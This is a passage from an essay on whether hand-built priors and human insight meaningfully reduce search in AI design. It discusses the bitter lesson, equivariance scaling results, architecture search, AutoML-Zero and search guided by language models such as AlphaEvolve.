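Even in this circuit, some details were probably accidents. Locusts have the same kind of circuit, but each Kenyon cell receives input from about half of the incoming neurons. Rajagopalan and Assisi (2020), in *Effect of Circuit Structure on Odor Representation in the Insect Olfactory System*, put the figure for the fruit fly at only 5%. Connections this sparse do less to make the cells differ from one another, but in their simulations the cells' activity still varied enough to separate similar smells. An engineer who had studied only locusts would have copied the higher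 figure and might have missed the saving from sparse connections.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient Intelligence gave a more ambitious biological rationale for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a small network for hard puzzles that they released in 2025. One of its benchmarks was ARC-AGI, in which a program must work out the rule behind a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one. HRM had 27 million weights and was trained on about 1,000 examples per benchmark, without first being trained on text. Wang and colleagues reported that it scored 40.3% on the first version of ARC-AGI.

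HRM's designers explained it by analogy with the cortex, where some regions work slowly on abstract information and others quickly on details. HRM has two recurrent modules. The fast one takes several steps, then the slow one takes a single step and sets a new context for the fast one, and the cycle repeats. HRM also uses a simpler mechanism, repeated correction during training, which researchers call deep supervision. After a full round of cycles, the network produces an answer and training corrects it. The network then starts another round from where it left off, up to 16 times.

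ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested HRM on hidden puzzles and measured 32%, a good score for such a small network. It then removed parts of the system to find out which mattered. Accuracy was about 19% with a single round of training per puzzle and about 39% with repeated rounds. Replacing the two-speed hierarchy with an ordinary network that made one pass per round lowered the score only to 35.7%. The repeated rounds therefore added about 20 points, and the hierarchy, which was modelled on the cortex, added about three. Altered copies of the puzzles, with rotated grids or swapped colours, were also essential.

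Later in 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, which dropped HRM's biological explanation and one of its two networks. She argued that the two internal states need no brain hierarchy to justify them, because one is the current answer and the other is the working that leads to it. A single two-layer network with about 7 million weights updates both. It scored about 45% on the first version of ARC-AGI, where HRM scored 40%, and 87% on a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles, where HRM scored 55%.

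Jolicoeur-Martineau's ablations on the Sudoku puzzles show that a training shortcut in HRM did much more harm than its hierarchy of two networks. Using two separate networks, as HRM does, lowered accuracy from 87% to 82%. Using the shortcut, which calculates weight corrections from only the last steps of each round, lowered it to 56.5%, almost as low as HRM's. Wang and colleagues had justified the shortcut with a mathematical argument and partly with biological plausibility.

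The analogy with the cortex may still have been useful. It gave Wang and colleagues a reason to build a small network that works on a problem in repeated rounds, and that idea remained useful after everything else was removed. But it also led them to keep a second network and a shortcut that made the system worse, which took two rounds of ablation to discover. These results come from small networks on grid puzzles, so a hierarchy of fast and slow modules could still help on longer tasks. Showing that would require comparing it with an ordinary network of the same size that gets the same number of rounds on each problem.

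## Does the bitter lesson show that hand-built priors matter little?

In the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a general method, repeated rounds of correction, helped far more than the hierarchy modelled on the cortex. Richard Sutton, who introduced temporal-difference learning, thinks the history of AI is full of such results. In his view, researchers keep building their own knowledge into machines, and these machines keep losing to methods that simply make good use of more computation. If he is right, much of the apparent saving from human ideas is temporary.

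### What Sutton claimed

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that the main lesson of 70 years of AI research is that general methods that exploit computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin. He attributes this to the exponentially falling cost of computation. If the available computing power were fixed, adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But far more computing power becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes.

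He gives four examples. The chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, while most computer-chess researchers had been trying to use human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. Researchers first tried to avoid search by using special features of the game, but success came from large-scale search combined with learning from self-play. In the 1970s DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored a competition in speech recognition. Entrants that built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. In computer vision, early programs looked for edges or cylinder-like shapes, and neural networks have since replaced them.

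Sutton sees the same pattern in all four. Researchers build in knowledge, which always helps in the short term but later stops helping and even holds back progress. The breakthrough then comes from scaling up search and learning. He concludes that researchers should stop building in simple ideas about space, objects, other agents or symmetries, because the real world is endlessly complex. They should build in only "meta-methods" that can find this complexity.

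His vision example doesn't fit this advice very well. He writes that modern vision networks use only convolution and certain kinds of invariance, but convolution is a hand-built assumption about space, and invariance is a type of symmetry.

### Three readings

People use the bitter lesson to support at least three claims. The most extreme is that hand-built priors never help. Sutton says they do help in the short term, and the no-free-lunch theorems rule the claim out because a learner with no prior cannot learn.

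A more moderate claim is that priors help until computing power grows enough, and then become useless or harmful. This is closest to what Sutton wrote. The third claim is that some kinds of prior last and others don't. For example, opening theory in chess might become less useful while an exact law of physics keeps its value.

Cheaper computing doesn't by itself make a prior obsolete. Suppose a prior lets a program reach some result with a tenth of the compute, and the price of compute halves every two years. A rival without the prior can reach the same result on the same budget about 6.6 years later. But by then the first program can also use ten times as much compute, so it is still ahead. The rival overtakes it only if the prior has some drawback that matters more at scale. The prior might be slightly wrong and so exclude the best solutions, run slowly on the fastest chips, or take up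 time that researchers could have spent on scaling. Sutton emphasises the last of these. He accepts that using knowledge and using computation need not conflict, but thinks that in practice they tend to.

### Taking human knowledge out of Go

DeepMind's Go programs come close to a controlled test, because each one started with less human knowledge than the last. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to imitate moves from human games and then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero, in 2017, used no human games and started from random play. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. It used four of Google's specialised chips during a game, compared with 48 for the earlier version.

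DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. This network remained better at predicting experts' moves, but the self-taught program, though weaker at first, became the stronger player within a day. Human games were therefore a useful prior briefly and then a handicap, perhaps because a network that imitates people also learns their mistakes.

In 2019, MuZero had no built-in simulator of the rules. It learned its own model of what would follow each move and matched the best earlier programs at Go, chess and shogi. It also learned to play Atari games.

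These programs kept other human ideas. AlphaGo Zero had the exact rules, a convolutional network, a search through possible moves, and extra training positions made by rotating and reflecting the board. MuZero kept the network and the search. In the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton describes AlphaGo as largely a scaled-up version of TD-Gammon, an earlier backgammon program that used temporal-difference learning, with an innovation in the search. Patel mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's point that MuZero needed separate training for each game. Sutton replies that its designers weren't trying to make one agent for all the games.

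DeepMind removed knowledge of how to play Go and kept ideas about how to learn and search. Go suited this approach unusually well. A computer can learn by playing itself millions of times, and the rules determine exactly who won, whereas a medical program can't generate its own patients to learn from.

### Built-in symmetry

Rotating a molecule leaves its energy the same and rotates the forces on its atoms with it. An equivariant network is built so that its output always changes with its input in this way. An ordinary network has to learn the symmetry from examples, and engineers often help it by adding randomly rotated copies of the training data, a form of data augmentation.

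AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's 2021 program for predicting the shapes of proteins, had rotational symmetry built into the part that places the atoms. AlphaFold 3, in 2024, dropped it. According to *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024), AlphaFold 3's developers found that equivariant designs didn't help and used data augmentation instead, as did a group that predicts the shapes of small molecules. This looks like a fifth case for Sutton's list, but AlphaFold 3 also differed from AlphaFold 2 in many other ways, so the change doesn't show how much the symmetry alone mattered.

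Brehmer and colleagues made a more controlled comparison. They simulated scenes in which three to ten solid objects fall and collide, and trained networks to predict where the objects would be a moment later. One network was an ordinary Transformer, and the other was a Transformer with symmetry under rotation, reflection and shifts built in. They trained both at many sizes, with budgets from 10^16 to 10^19 FLOP, and fitted a curve to the lowest loss that each could reach with training compute *C*:

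ordinary loss = 1.03 / *C*^0.268

equivariant loss = 0.14 / *C*^0.236

Setting the two equal gives the compute-equivalent gain from symmetry:

| Compute used by the equivariant network | Ordinary loss relative to equivariant loss | Compute the ordinary network needs to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | 2.3 times | 21 times |
| 10^17 FLOP | 2.1 times | 16 times |
| 10^18 FLOP | 2.0 times | 12 times |
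| 10^19 FLOP | 1.8 times | 9 times |

The loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a factor of about two in the loss corresponds to about one order of magnitude in compute. Taken literally, the formulas imply that the ordinary Transformer does better above about 10^27 FLOP. But the margins of error on the two exponents overlap, so the advantage over it might equally well stay constant or grow. The experiments also stopped eight orders of magnitude short of that point.

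These figures are counts of operations, not running times. Runs with the same number of operations differed in running time by up to a factor of ten, and the equivariant network left much of the hardware idle. With existing software, longer running times could therefore cancel most of the gain. Brehmer and colleagues count operations because they think better software could recover the lost time.

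They also kept the compute at 10^18 FLOP and varied the amount of distinct training data by five orders of magnitude. When data was scarce, the ordinary Transformer did much worse than the equivariant one. Data augmentation closed that gap when the network trained on the same data thousands of times. When there was enough data for the network to see each example only once, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant Transformer still did better. Its prior therefore saved compute even when examples were plentiful, which we would not expect if priors merely replaced data.

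The ordinary Transformer in this test also had human knowledge built in. Half of its attention heads could use only information from the same object, and its final step forced each object to move as a rigid whole. Enforcing rigidity substantially improved the results in early trials. The experiment therefore measures only the value of adding one more prior to a model that already had some.

In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found that the advantage of built-in symmetry grows with scale. They trained networks on 34 million molecular samples to predict a molecule's energy and the force on each atom. They compared four designs, from one with no built-in rotational symmetry to one that represents geometry in great detail and keeps it consistent under rotation. The designs with more symmetry had larger scaling exponents, meaning their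 error fell faster as compute grew. Their lead also widened when compute was measured in hours on identical chips, which addresses the objection about idle hardware because those hours include idle time.

They also tried to give the ordinary network the symmetry without building it in. A training penalty for answers that failed to rotate correctly didn't bring the same benefit. Averaging the network's answers over several rotated copies of a molecule lowered the error by a constant factor but left the exponent unchanged. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh explicitly disagree with the usual reading of Sutton and conclude that developers should not rely on a network to learn basic symmetries in training, especially at large scale.

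However, their experiment leaves out the most important rival, the ordinary Transformer. Transformers were unstable on this task, so the researchers instead used a simpler network in which atoms exchange information with one another. Their largest models also had to fit in the memory of one chip.

Building in a symmetry could change the exponent. Rocha and colleagues explain that a network made of flat pieces needs about ε^(−*d*/2) of them to approximate a curved function of *d* variables with an error below ε. Suppose the function depends only on the distance from a central point in three-dimensional space. A learner without that information has to cover all three dimensions, so cutting the error tenfold takes about 32 times as many pieces (10^1.5). With the rotational symmetry built in, the learner has to cover only the distance and needs about 3.2 times as many (10^0.5). Its relative advantage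 grows tenfold with every tenfold cut in the error. A mirror symmetry would only halve the space to cover, which would halve the number of pieces at any error level.

This can't be the whole explanation. Brehmer and colleagues also built in rotational symmetry and found no clear difference in the exponents. Real networks also exploit structure that this calculation ignores.

Networks trained on photographs seem able to learn much of the symmetry themselves. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) reports that model size, the amount of data or the training recipe can have more effect than architecture on how equivariant an image network becomes. Networks designed to be equivariant also broke the symmetry in their inner layers, mainly through aliasing, the distortion that appears when a coarse grid samples fine detail.

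Convolution lost its lead on photographs while rotational symmetry kept its lead in these physical tasks, plausibly because the symmetry of physics is exact. Building in an exact symmetry cannot rule out the right answer, but convolution's small windows can, because distant parts of a photograph may be related.

### Would language models benefit from specialised designs?

No known exact symmetry of language is as useful as rotational symmetry is for molecules. Developers use much the same Transformer for web text, code and mathematics, so language is a good place to look for the disadvantages of a general design.

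On small artificial tasks, Teney and colleagues found that tuned Transformers learned faster but often did worse on other tasks. They think this is why few specialised components catch on beyond such tests. They acknowledge that their tuned designs have little direct practical use, because the standard components take less computation. This is another case in which a better prior can do worse on actual hardware.

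In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) extended the test to more realistic data. They trained more than 6,000 small language models on seven datasets, including web text, Shakespeare, Java and Python code, and school mathematics. They used much the same method as before, tuning two functions described by 64 numbers each.

The tuned designs did better than the standard Transformer on all seven datasets. Designs tuned on ordinary language usually also helped with code and did about as well as the standard one on mathematics. Designs tuned on mathematics did worse than the standard one on language and code. Even within mathematics, different designs worked best for different problems. Tuning improved accuracy by 1.3% for a single model trained on all 56 types of question, and by 3.5% to 7.5% for models trained on one type each.

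The tuned functions contain only 128 numbers, so a very small amount of information in the design can make learning easier. But training found those numbers, not a person. The functions are evidence that good priors exist, and they don't contradict Sutton, who wants machines to find such structure themselves.

The models had only 40 to 120 million weights, and Teney and colleagues leave open whether the gains would persist in larger models. In the mathematics tests, the gains did persist with more training data and deeper networks.

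More data may never replace some priors. Rocha and colleagues cite a study of 20,910 networks in which architecture type predicted whether a network would work on inputs unlike its training data. Sometimes even very large amounts of data and training time did not help, although the networks had enough capacity.

### Did human ingenuity disappear or move?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton's essay about a week after it appeared. His *A Better Lesson* argues that successful systems still depend on human ingenuity, which people now put into the architecture, the training procedure and the data. His first example is convolution, which means a network doesn't have to learn that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. He writes that learning this would increase the computation needed "by many orders of magnitude".

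Later results support the direction of this claim but not its size. On small pictures, a dense network matched a convolutional one after training on about 240 times (2.4 orders of magnitude) as many images. This ratio is for training images, not compute. Vision Transformers, which keep part of convolution's weight sharing, eventually needed less compute than convolutional networks.

Brooks also describes a network that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red. Engineers could fix the error by collecting and labelling more pictures, but Brooks thinks this builds in knowledge just as much as adding a stage that corrects for colour would. Labels do contain human knowledge, but a large organisation can collect ten times as many pictures much more easily than its engineers can have ten times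 as many good ideas. Patel similarly interprets the lesson as the claim that hand-tuning works but scales much worse than compute, and Sutton agreed with him.

Brooks also objected on grounds of cost, pointing out that improvements in single chips were slowing and that only very large companies could afford the biggest training runs. Those runs have kept growing despite the slowdown because companies spent more. AlphaStar used about 10^23 FLOP in 2019, while Brehmer and colleagues put the largest language models of 2024 at about 10^25. This growth has made his worry about who can afford such training more serious.

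More recent research also suggests that human ingenuity has moved. In *The Illusion of Replacement*, Rezaee (2026) reviewed 186 papers on whether language models can replace specialised networks for data such as tables, molecules and time series. They did well in some settings, such as when there were very few examples, but he found no evidence that they can replace specialised networks in general. For instance, developers of protein language models added information about three-dimensional structure after finding that the sequence alone wasn't enough. In one study he cites, three well-known forecasting systems performed as well or better with their language models removed, and they trained and ran up to a thousand times faster.

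Rezaee concludes in his review that specialisation is "relocated rather than eliminated", though he was its only author and chose the papers alone. One of his examples shows that a prior doesn't have to come from a specialised architecture. TabPFN, a network for tables of data, gets most of its prior from training on a very large number of artificial problems, but people still had to decide which kinds of problem to generate.

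Sutton recommends building in methods that can discover structure, and the Transformer's attention mechanism is such a method. Some people take the Transformer as evidence against him because it is a human design, but he didn't claim that human ideas don't matter. Attention's advantage over older recurrent networks seems to grow with scale, so computing power has made this human idea more valuable.

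Still, the distinction between a general method and built-in knowledge isn't sharp. A Transformer without position codes ignores the order of its tokens. Brehmer and colleagues point out that this is a built-in symmetry, and symmetries are among the things Sutton warns against building in.

Sutton also told Patel in 2025 that gradient descent only finds a solution to the problems a network has seen, and that nothing in the algorithm favours a solution that generalises well. A network generalises when it applies what it learned in one situation to others. When networks do this well, he said, it is because researchers kept trying things until something worked. If so, researchers still do part of the search by trial and error, even in systems that rely on massive computation.

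### Do language models obey the lesson?

Many people have used Sutton's essay to justify ever larger language models, but he is not sure that these models are an example of the bitter lesson. They use enormous amounts of computation, as the general methods he favors do, but they also learn from enormous amounts of human knowledge in the form of text. Because systems that learn from their own experience can get more data than people have written, he expects them to overtake language models, which would be another case of the bitter lesson.

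Patel suggested that language models could be the starting point for such systems. Sutton replied that in every case covered by the bitter lesson, researchers could have started with human knowledge and then added the scalable method. He sees no reason in principle why this has to fail, but says it has always turned out badly in practice. He speculates that people become locked into the knowledge-based approach.

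AlphaGo Zero supports the bitter lesson, since it learned without human games and played better than earlier versions that used them. But every game of Go has a winner, so even two programs that play at random get a useful signal from the result. Most tasks lack this advantage. A program that types at random, for example, will practically never prove a theorem. Where rewards are rare, human text may be much harder to do without, even if it limits what the system learns later.

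Sutton also doubts that a language model contains knowledge that could serve as a prior. A prior, he says, is an initial belief about what is true or what to do, and it needs a goal or later event that can prove it right or wrong. He thinks predicting the next word provides neither. Patel pointed to models that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that a system can have a goal in mathematics, but said finding a proof is closer to planning, while a system has to learn about the physical world by acting in it.

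When Patel asked whether the lesson would still apply after human-level AI arrives, Sutton said it was an observation about a particular 70 years and need not apply to the next 70.

### How scale changes what a prior saves

The lesson matters for estimates of how much search human ideas save, because an idea's value can change with scale. The saving may shrink, as it did in the curves Brehmer and colleagues fitted, or it may grow or turn into a loss. An estimate from small experiments could therefore be too high or too low for a much larger training run.

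A hand-built prior can save a lot of search even if larger systems later do better without it. Researchers do most of their testing on small models, where priors help most. If a prior makes a small network work with a tenth of the compute, they can test ten times as many other ideas with the same total compute. But some of those ideas may depend on the prior, and researchers will have to test them again without it.

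A prior reduces the compute needed for the final, largest training run only if it still helps at that scale. Suppose a prior cuts the compute needed by a factor of ten up to 10^27 FLOP and gives no savings beyond that. If human-level AI needs 10^30 FLOP without the prior, the prior doesn't make the final run any smaller, however useful it was in earlier runs. If human-level AI needs only 10^26 FLOP, the prior saves the full factor of ten. In the Vision Transformer experiments, convolution stopped helping somewhere between 9 million and 90 million training images. For built-in rotational symmetry in physical tasks, nobody has yet run an experiment large enough to find the scale at which it stops helping.

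## Can automated search find these designs without human insight?

Most of the evidence so far comes from researchers who removed one human idea from a system and measured how much worse it performed. A more direct test is to have a program search for designs and count how many it has to try. If the program could quickly find convolution or gradient descent without any human ideas to build on, then having people supply those methods would save very little search.

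### Who invents learning algorithms?

Steven Byrnes argued in 2021 that no program had found such designs without human insight. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he points out that people invented, understood and programmed every familiar learning algorithm, including convolutional networks and temporal-difference learning. He expects the same of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn about any subject as people do. Engineers who wanted a machine that flaps its wings studied animals and aerodynamics rather than breeding generations of body plans and keeping the ones that flew.

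Byrnes expects this to continue because automated search works best for programs that take little computation to run and are too complicated for a person to write. For example, a program that labels photographs can run thousands of times a second and has to contain details such as the shape and colouring of trucks. Learning algorithms can take weeks to run once on a supercomputer, so it is hard to test large numbers of them. They also work by fairly simple principles that people can find by thinking. Byrnes accepts that searches will adjust settings such as the number of layers, but he doesn't count this as automated invention because people still supply most of the design.

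One commenter objected that the post ignored Sutton's bitter lesson and the research programme of the computer scientist Jeff Clune. In 2019 Clune proposed building "AI-generating algorithms", which would search for network designs, learning rules and training environments with as little hand design as possible. The commenter also cited a 2021 search by John Co-Reyes and colleagues, in which simulated evolution arrived at temporal-difference learning.

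Byrnes replied that all of Sutton's successful examples are learning algorithms that people wrote, so the lesson doesn't imply that researchers should stop inventing them. He also calculated that Co-Reyes's search had contributed only the formula for the error that training minimises, which contains at most 104 bits. People had written the rest of the program, probably thousands of lines. The researchers had also designed the search space so that it could express existing algorithms, which is why the search could find temporal-difference learning.

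Other commenters disagreed about what counts as a learning algorithm. GPT-3 can pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, using a procedure that gradient descent found and no person wrote. Byrnes excludes this kind of learning because he doubts it is enough for AGI. A commenter who included it thought slow progress in learning to learn suggested that the approach would need more computation, perhaps 10^33 operations instead of 10^28, but was still possible.

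They also disagreed about efficiency. Byrnes expected a learning algorithm that emerges inside a black box to run many orders of magnitude slower than one that people understand, because neither programmers nor their software tools could optimise it. The commenter expected a slowdown of well under tenfold, since engineers can choose a network whose basic operations suit their chips.

### Searching among human parts

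A neural architecture search needs a set of permitted designs, a method for choosing which ones to try, and a way to score them. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used a small recurrent network, the controller, to design an image network one choice at a time. For each convolutional layer, it chose a filter height and width of 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels, one of four numbers of filters, and which earlier layers to connect to. They then trained the image network for 50 passes through the CIFAR-10 pictures and measured its accuracy on 5,000 others. This accuracy was the controller's reward, so training made the controller more likely to repeat choices that had led to good networks.

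These options allow 64 versions of each layer, or about 10^27 15-layer networks before counting the connections. Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) reports that this took 800 graphics processors (GPUs) three to four weeks. The best network had an error rate of 3.65%, compared with 3.74% for a similar network designed by people. Another human design did better, at 3.46%.

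The 3.65% error also depended on human help. When the controller chose only the filters and connections, its best network had an error of 5.50%. The error fell to 4.47% when Zoph and Le let it use pooling at two fixed places and had it design densely connected blocks of three layers. It fell to 3.65% when they added 40 filters to every layer.

In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) used simulated evolution instead of a controller. Their method repeatedly picks a few designs at random from a population, copies the best of them with a small random change, and discards the population's oldest design, however good it is. They describe the resulting design, AmoebaNet-A, as the first evolved image classifier to surpass human designs. A larger version labelled 83.9% of the ImageNet test pictures correctly, a record at the time. On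 the same hardware, evolution found good designs sooner than a well-known reinforcement learning method, especially early in the search.

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, reported that such early searches took thousands of GPU-days and asked how much the search methods contributed. They picked designs at random from the space that leading methods searched. In one version, they trained every design briefly, kept the best quarter, trained those four times as long, and repeated this. In the other, they trained a single set of weights shared by all the designs and used it to rank 2,000 random designs.

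One test was to design a recurrent cell, the part of a recurrent network that updates its state, for predicting the next word in a text. The measure was perplexity, the number of equally likely words that would leave a model as uncertain as it is on average, so lower is better.

| Recurrent cell | Method | Perplexity | Search cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with a good training recipe | People | 57.3 | – |
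| LSTM with an improved output layer | People | 54.4 | – |
| Zoph and Le's cell | Reinforcement learning | 64.0 | 10,000 CPU-days |
| ENAS | Reinforcement learning | 56.3 (58.6 when others tested it) | At least 0.5 GPU-days |
| DARTS | Gradient descent | 55.7 (55.9 in a second run) | 2 GPU-days |
| Random search, brief training | Chance | 56.4 | 2 GPU-days |
| Random search, shared weights | Chance | 55.5 (56.5 in a second run) | 1.25 GPU-days |

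The differences between DARTS, a leading method, and random search are about as large as the differences between two runs of the same method. On CIFAR-10, random search with brief training had an error of 2.85%, compared with 2.89% for ENAS, though DARTS still did better. Random search had looked much worse in earlier studies, partly because they tried very few random designs, and one study tried only one.

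The rules that Li and Talwalkar describe allow about 2.6 billion recurrent cells, and their random search with brief training tried just over 300. That many random picks will include a good enough cell 95% of the time if one cell in a hundred is good enough, but will almost certainly miss if only one in a million is. So good designs must have been common in this space, because people had filled it with parts that already worked. The first two rows of the table also suggest that the cell was not the most important choice. A well-trained LSTM beat Zoph and Le's cell, and an LSTM with a better output layer beat every cell that a search had found. Li and Talwalkar's own cell would probably improve with that output layer too.

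*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* argues that large-scale architecture search wastes compute, because the best known way to get a capable system on a given budget is to choose the settings using small models and then train one big model. OpenAI, for example, predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. According to the essay, all the tuning for GPT-4 probably took less compute than the final training run. That may have been unusual, since Epoch AI later estimated that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, and much less to the final training runs of released models. Companies still do a great deal of outer search, but people choose most of the candidates.

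### Starting from school mathematics

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, removed most of the human-designed parts. They represented a learning algorithm as a program with three functions. "Setup" fills the memory with starting values, "Predict" turns an example into an answer, and "Learn" changes the memory after the program receives the correct answer. Each line of the program applies one of 65 operations, such as adding two numbers, taking a sine, multiplying a matrix by a vector, or drawing a random number. The researchers chose operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, before calculus. The list has no derivatives, so a program that uses a gradient has to build it from simpler steps.

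The search began with empty programs and used the same kind of evolution as AmoebaNet. A random change could add or remove a line, rewrite a whole function, or replace one variable or constant. To score programs quickly, the researchers made many small tasks that each required telling two classes of CIFAR-10 pictures apart. They used random matrices to compress each picture from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256. One processor core could then test 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second.

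The main experiments used 10,000 processes for five days. Real, Liang and colleagues report, in an entry for a prize in evolutionary computation, that a single experiment evaluated a trillion algorithms. If each process ran on one core at about 10^10 FLOP per second, the experiment took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP.

Good programs are extremely rare in this space. Real and colleagues first tried random search on very easy problems, allowing only the necessary operations and fixing the program's length. Even then, only about one random program in ten million did better than linear regression trained by gradient descent. For some other simple tasks, the rate was as low as one in 10^12. Evolution succeeded five times as often as random search on the linear regression task, and its advantage grew on harder tasks. In a blog post, Real and Liang (2020) say that evolution can be tens of thousands of times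 faster. In the architecture searches, by contrast, human-designed parts had made good designs so common that random choice was nearly as good as the best methods.

The first useful programs on the picture tasks were linear models with fixed weights. Later programs learned their weights with a flawed form of gradient descent, and further changes soon corrected the flaw. The best final program added random noise to its input to make two slightly different copies. It multiplied the copies together through a matrix of weights, scaled every gradient to the same length, and made its predictions with the sum of all the weights it had held during training. Researchers had already invented versions of all these techniques.

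On full-sized pictures, this program distinguished two classes with 84.1% accuracy. A network with two layers of weights scored 82.2% and a linear model 77.7%, after the researchers had used as much compute to tune them as to find and tune the evolved program. The program's accuracy fell most, by 4.1 points, without summing the weights. Removing the noise lowered it by only 0.2 points.

The search also found different techniques for different problems. When programs had only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs added noise inside the network, a known protection against memorising the data. None of the 30 runs with 800 examples did. When training was short, all 30 runs gradually reduced the size of the learning steps, compared with 3 of 30 when training was ten times longer.

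The most famous rediscovery, backpropagation in a network with two layers of weights, came from an easier experiment. Another network of the same form had produced the correct answers, so the researchers knew that such a network could solve the task. They fixed the length of each function and allowed only operations that appear in the known solution, which meant three for Predict and eight for Learn. The later picture experiments allowed 58 for each. Predict had 3 lines and Learn had 9, so the shorter lists reduced the number of possible sequences of operations by a factor of

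(58/3)^3 × (58/8)^9 ≈ 4 × 10^11

That is about 38 bits of human help. It shortened the search by less than a factor of 2^38, because evolution builds on partly correct programs. But without such help, the best program from the picture experiments had only one weight matrix, so it didn't need to pass errors back through a layer.

The search could not have found convolution, because its programs could not represent it. The random compression also mixed all the pixels together, which removed the layout that convolution depends on. Programs handled one example at a time, which ruled out batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales a network's signals using statistics from a batch of examples. They had no loops, so evolution could produce a deep network only by discovering every layer separately. Real and Liang acknowledge that the method had not yet produced a fundamentally new algorithm.

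People also had to improve the search itself. In a smaller setup with 1,000 processes, the basic method never beat a plain neural network in 30 runs. Four changes by the researchers, including recognising programs that behave identically and stopping weak ones early, raised the success rate to 53%. With a tenth of the processes, the improved method succeeded only 10% of the time. Rediscovering techniques that are now in textbooks took both human ideas and a great deal of compute.

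### Improving designs that already work

Later searches started from good human designs. In 2021 David So and colleagues at Google published Primer, an evolved version of the Transformer. Their search could change the basic operations of the Transformer's program, but it started from a population of Transformers. Two changes accounted for most of the improvement. One squared the output of a common function inside the network, and the other added a small convolution after the steps that compute queries, keys and values. The convolution gave attention some of the preference for nearby tokens that it otherwise lacks.

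With 500 million weights, Primer needed about a quarter of the training compute of the original design in one test. With 1.9 billion weights it needed about a third, a saving of roughly 0.5 orders of magnitude. Primer's advantage over the Transformer also grew with scale, according to So and colleagues. The search found a design that people had missed, but it combined human ideas, including attention and convolution.

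In 2023, members of the same group searched for training rules and found Lion, which adjusts each weight by a fixed amount in the direction that recent gradients favour. Their evolutionary search started from AdamW, the standard rule, and they simplified the resulting program by hand. Lion cut compute by up to a factor of five in one image experiment, but on language models it performed about the same as Adam or slightly better.

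Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a stronger case for machine discovery in *Nature* in 2025. They trained a "meta-network" to work out how a game-playing program should learn. The meta-network takes in a record of play and sets targets for the program's choices and predictions. The program then adjusts its weights to bring its choices and predictions closer to those targets. The researchers improved the meta-network by measuring how changes to it affected the programs' later rewards. After training on 57 Atari games, it produced a learning rule that beat all previous rules on those games. The rule also beat several leading methods on games that the search had not used.

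Finding the rule took about 600 million steps of experience per game, roughly as much as three ordinary experiments on the full set of games. The researchers argue that people usually need many more experiments to develop such a rule. They gave some of the player's predictions no fixed meaning, and the meta-network developed its own way of using them. Like temporal-difference learning, the rule used later predictions to correct earlier ones.

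This result weakens Byrnes's claim that automated search doesn't produce learning algorithms. The rule competes with the best human rules, and it is stored in the weights of a network, so people cannot directly read how it works. However, the researchers decided that the player would have a policy and an estimate of each action's value. They also chose a recurrent network that reads the record backwards and trained it with a standard human-designed reinforcement learning method, so the search still relied on one human learning rule to replace another. Using games also helped, because a program can get scores for millions of attempts.

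### Search guided by language models

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is an evolutionary search in which language models, rather than random mutations, change the programs. A person supplies a starting program and an automatic way to score it. The system gives a language model some of the best programs so far, with their scores, and prompts it for improvements. It then runs the new programs, keeps the good ones and repeats. AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method needs. It also sped up a calculation used to train Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut their total training time by about 1%.

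Other groups soon adapted the approach. ShinkaEvolve, from Sakana AI, needed only about 150 attempts to improve on the best known way of packing circles into a square. It also found a new training penalty for models that divide their work among specialised parts. Another 2025 system, ASI-Arch, designed variants of attention that need less computation on long texts. It ran 1,773 experiments in 20,000 GPU-hours, and its developers report 106 designs that matched or beat the best existing ones. They had given it summaries of about 100 research papers and a human design to start from.

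These systems need far fewer trials than AutoML-Zero because a language model, trained on textbooks, research papers and a great deal of working code, rarely proposes nonsense. If, for example, a useful change appears once in 10^12 random edits but once in 100 suggestions from a language model, the model supplies about 33 bits of guidance per useful change (log2 of 10^10). Most of this guidance probably comes from what people wrote, so language models seem mainly to reuse human insight, including the recorded results of failed experiments.

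These systems can still add something new, because nobody had written down the 48-multiplication method. But this doesn't show that the same system could have invented attention without having read about it. A better test would be to train a model only on text from before 2014, give it a translation task, score its designs, and count how many it tries before it finds attention. Even that model would have read about neural networks, backpropagation and alignment in translation, so the test would measure only the value of the last step.

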